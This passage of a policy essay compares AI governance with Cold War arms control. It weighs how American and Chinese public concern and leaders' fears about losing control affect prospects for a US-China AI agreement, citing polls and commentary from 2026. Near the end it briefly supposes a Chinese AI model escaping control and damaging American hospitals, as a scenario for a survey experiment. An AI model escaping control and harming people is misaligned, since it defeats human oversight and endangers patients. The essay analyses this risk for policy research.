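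President Eisenhower was open to arms control in the 1950s but preferred other proposals to a ban on nuclear tests. Public protest against the tests, in the United States and abroad, led his administration to give priority to ending them.

Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, also tested the link statistically and found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks during the Cold War, even after controlling for other influences. Such an analysis can control only for causes that the researcher measured, and a frightening international situation could produce both protests and talks. His case studies make that explanation less likely for the freeze, because they show officials reacting to the campaign.

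Europeans also had some influence. Macmillan recounts that Reagan acknowledged being more willing to reconsider deploying missiles abroad because European leaders faced pressure from protesters. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range land-based missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power was at least as important to that treaty as the protests, so we can't tell from it what public pressure would have achieved alone.

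### What differs with AI

The nuclear freeze movement influenced American policy even though the Soviet Union had no comparable mass movement, so low public concern in China need not prevent talks. Some American activists also worked directly with influential Soviet figures, much as Western and Chinese AI scientists now issue joint statements.

In other respects AI is a harder case:

- **What to count:** Each superpower could count many of the other's missiles from space. A copied AI model fits on a few storage devices.
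- **Who benefits:** Few people used a nuclear missile in their daily work. More than a billion people use AI, and companies earn money from each improvement.
- **What a lead is worth:** By the 1980s each superpower could destroy the other, so a few extra missiles changed little. Many officials believe that a lead in AI could bring a decisive advantage, which makes stopping while behind much less attractive.
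- **What Europeans control:** Washington needed European governments to host its missiles. It doesn't need their consent to train a model in Texas, although American companies do want to sell in Europe.
- **What people can picture:** Survivors and photographs of Hiroshima showed what nuclear weapons do. Nobody has seen humanity lose control of AI, and public fear of it may fade more easily.

The warnings of September 2026 fit Knopf's finding that pressure affects the agenda more than the terms. Shortly before Trump and Xi met in Washington, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of their agenda. But Trump wrote before the meeting, according to Lee, that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and neither side agreed to slow down. Trump also called efforts to constrain AI a "sick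 conspiracy" that would benefit only China, a charge similar to Reagan's about Soviet agents.

The alarm can't have caused the original decision to talk. Trump and Xi agreed to begin a government dialogue on AI in Beijing in May, four months before the warnings, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Public concern may have made the dialogue more urgent or led the two governments to add the incident channel, but only records of the talks could show whether it did.

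### Does low Chinese concern leave Beijing free to race?

David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, has argued that public attitudes give China an advantage. *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (Bove, 2026) reports his warning in January 2026 that a "fit of pessimism" could lead Americans to overregulate AI and lose the race. He cited a survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans saw AI as more beneficial than harmful.

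His argument holds only if public worry produces rules and those rules slow development. There is some evidence for the first condition. American states have passed AI laws, and Bove notes that both the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, have called for limits on building data centres. But worry has not produced a federal law on frontier AI, while China, with a less worried public, requires companies to assess and register most public chatbots before release. China's example shows that a government can regulate AI strictly without much public fear of it, although its rules mostly concern content and so aren't evidence that Beijing is holding back its most capable models.

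Low public concern in China may remove one source of pressure to slow AI development. Chinese leaders don't face voters who want a slower pace, and censors would probably stop anyone from organising a campaign for one. But low concern doesn't give Beijing a reason to race, and the United States has raced at least as hard even though its public is far more worried.

Others argue that the leadership's own fears matter more than the public's. In Newsio's *China's AI balancing act* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, says that the Chinese government would have an incentive not to build artificial general intelligence even if the United States didn't exist, because it wants to remain in control. Chinese officials have expressed the same worry. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes China's UN ambassador telling the Security Council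 in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". But MIRI, an American institute that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, has an interest in collecting encouraging statements, and an ambassador's speech is weak evidence of what Beijing would give up in an agreement.

Tegmark's argument also depends on what Chinese leaders believe. A government that wants control has a reason to avoid building powerful AI only if it expects to lose control of it. If it thinks its engineers can control such a system, the same wish for control becomes a reason to build one. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* describes both Xi's desire for faster innovation and the Party's habits of caution and ideological control, which could hold Chinese AI back.

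The evidence favours the view that Chinese public opinion matters less than the leadership's views, at least on loss of control. But no survey covers the officials who would have to consent to a limit on AI, so any estimate of which agreements China would accept is conjecture. The public could still indirectly affect what China would accept. If job losses led to widespread unrest, for example, Beijing might slow the use of AI at work while continuing to develop more powerful models.

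### Does Western alarm help or feed the race?

In the conjoint experiment, people who saw AI as a risk supported safety more strongly, but no such pattern appeared for international rules. International rules appealed most to people who already favoured working with other countries, even if it meant giving up some national sovereignty. More fear of AI could therefore strengthen support for safety without adding much support for a treaty.

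There is also some evidence for the opposite effect, in which alarm makes people more eager to win. America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, polled the same people on AI policy before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%.

Even after that prompt, 50% still preferred limits on AI development in the United States. The poll measured an immediate reaction and had no comparison group that skipped the prompt, so some people may have given the answer they thought was expected. The prompt also raised alarm about China, not about AI escaping control. Only 4% of Americans in the poll had a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply, which suggests that distrust would narrow the range of strict agreements that could win approval in the United States.

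Politicians can use a rival's progress in the same way. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat leading American systems on several tests in July 2026, Sacks called the result "concerning" and used it to argue for light regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). The argument may appeal to many voters, because public attitudes broadly match the White House's view of AI as a race, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*.

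Western alarm can also strengthen the suspicion in Beijing that such warnings are meant to hold China back. Lee reports that Chinese state media called the September proposals to slow AI a "Cold War playbook". ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) found that China and the United States each saw the other as the main problem. Xiao argues that practical cooperation on safety is still possible alongside competition, and the incident channel partly supports that view.

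Public alarm about AI probably helps an agreement when people fear that any country's AI might escape control, because both sides then have a reason to accept limits. Fear of what a rival will do with AI instead gives each side a reason to speed up its own development. Most polls don't separate the two fears well enough to show which is growing faster.

A serious accident could increase both support for strict limits on AI and distrust of other countries. Lundgren and Tallberg compare attitudes to AI with attitudes to nuclear power, which have changed sharply after major events. If a Chinese model escaped and damaged American hospitals, Americans might become more willing to accept strict limits on AI but less willing to believe that China would obey them. In the worked example, the first change would widen the overlap and the second would narrow it. Nobody has tested which change would be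 larger. A survey experiment could test this by describing the same accident to all respondents and varying only the country that built the model.
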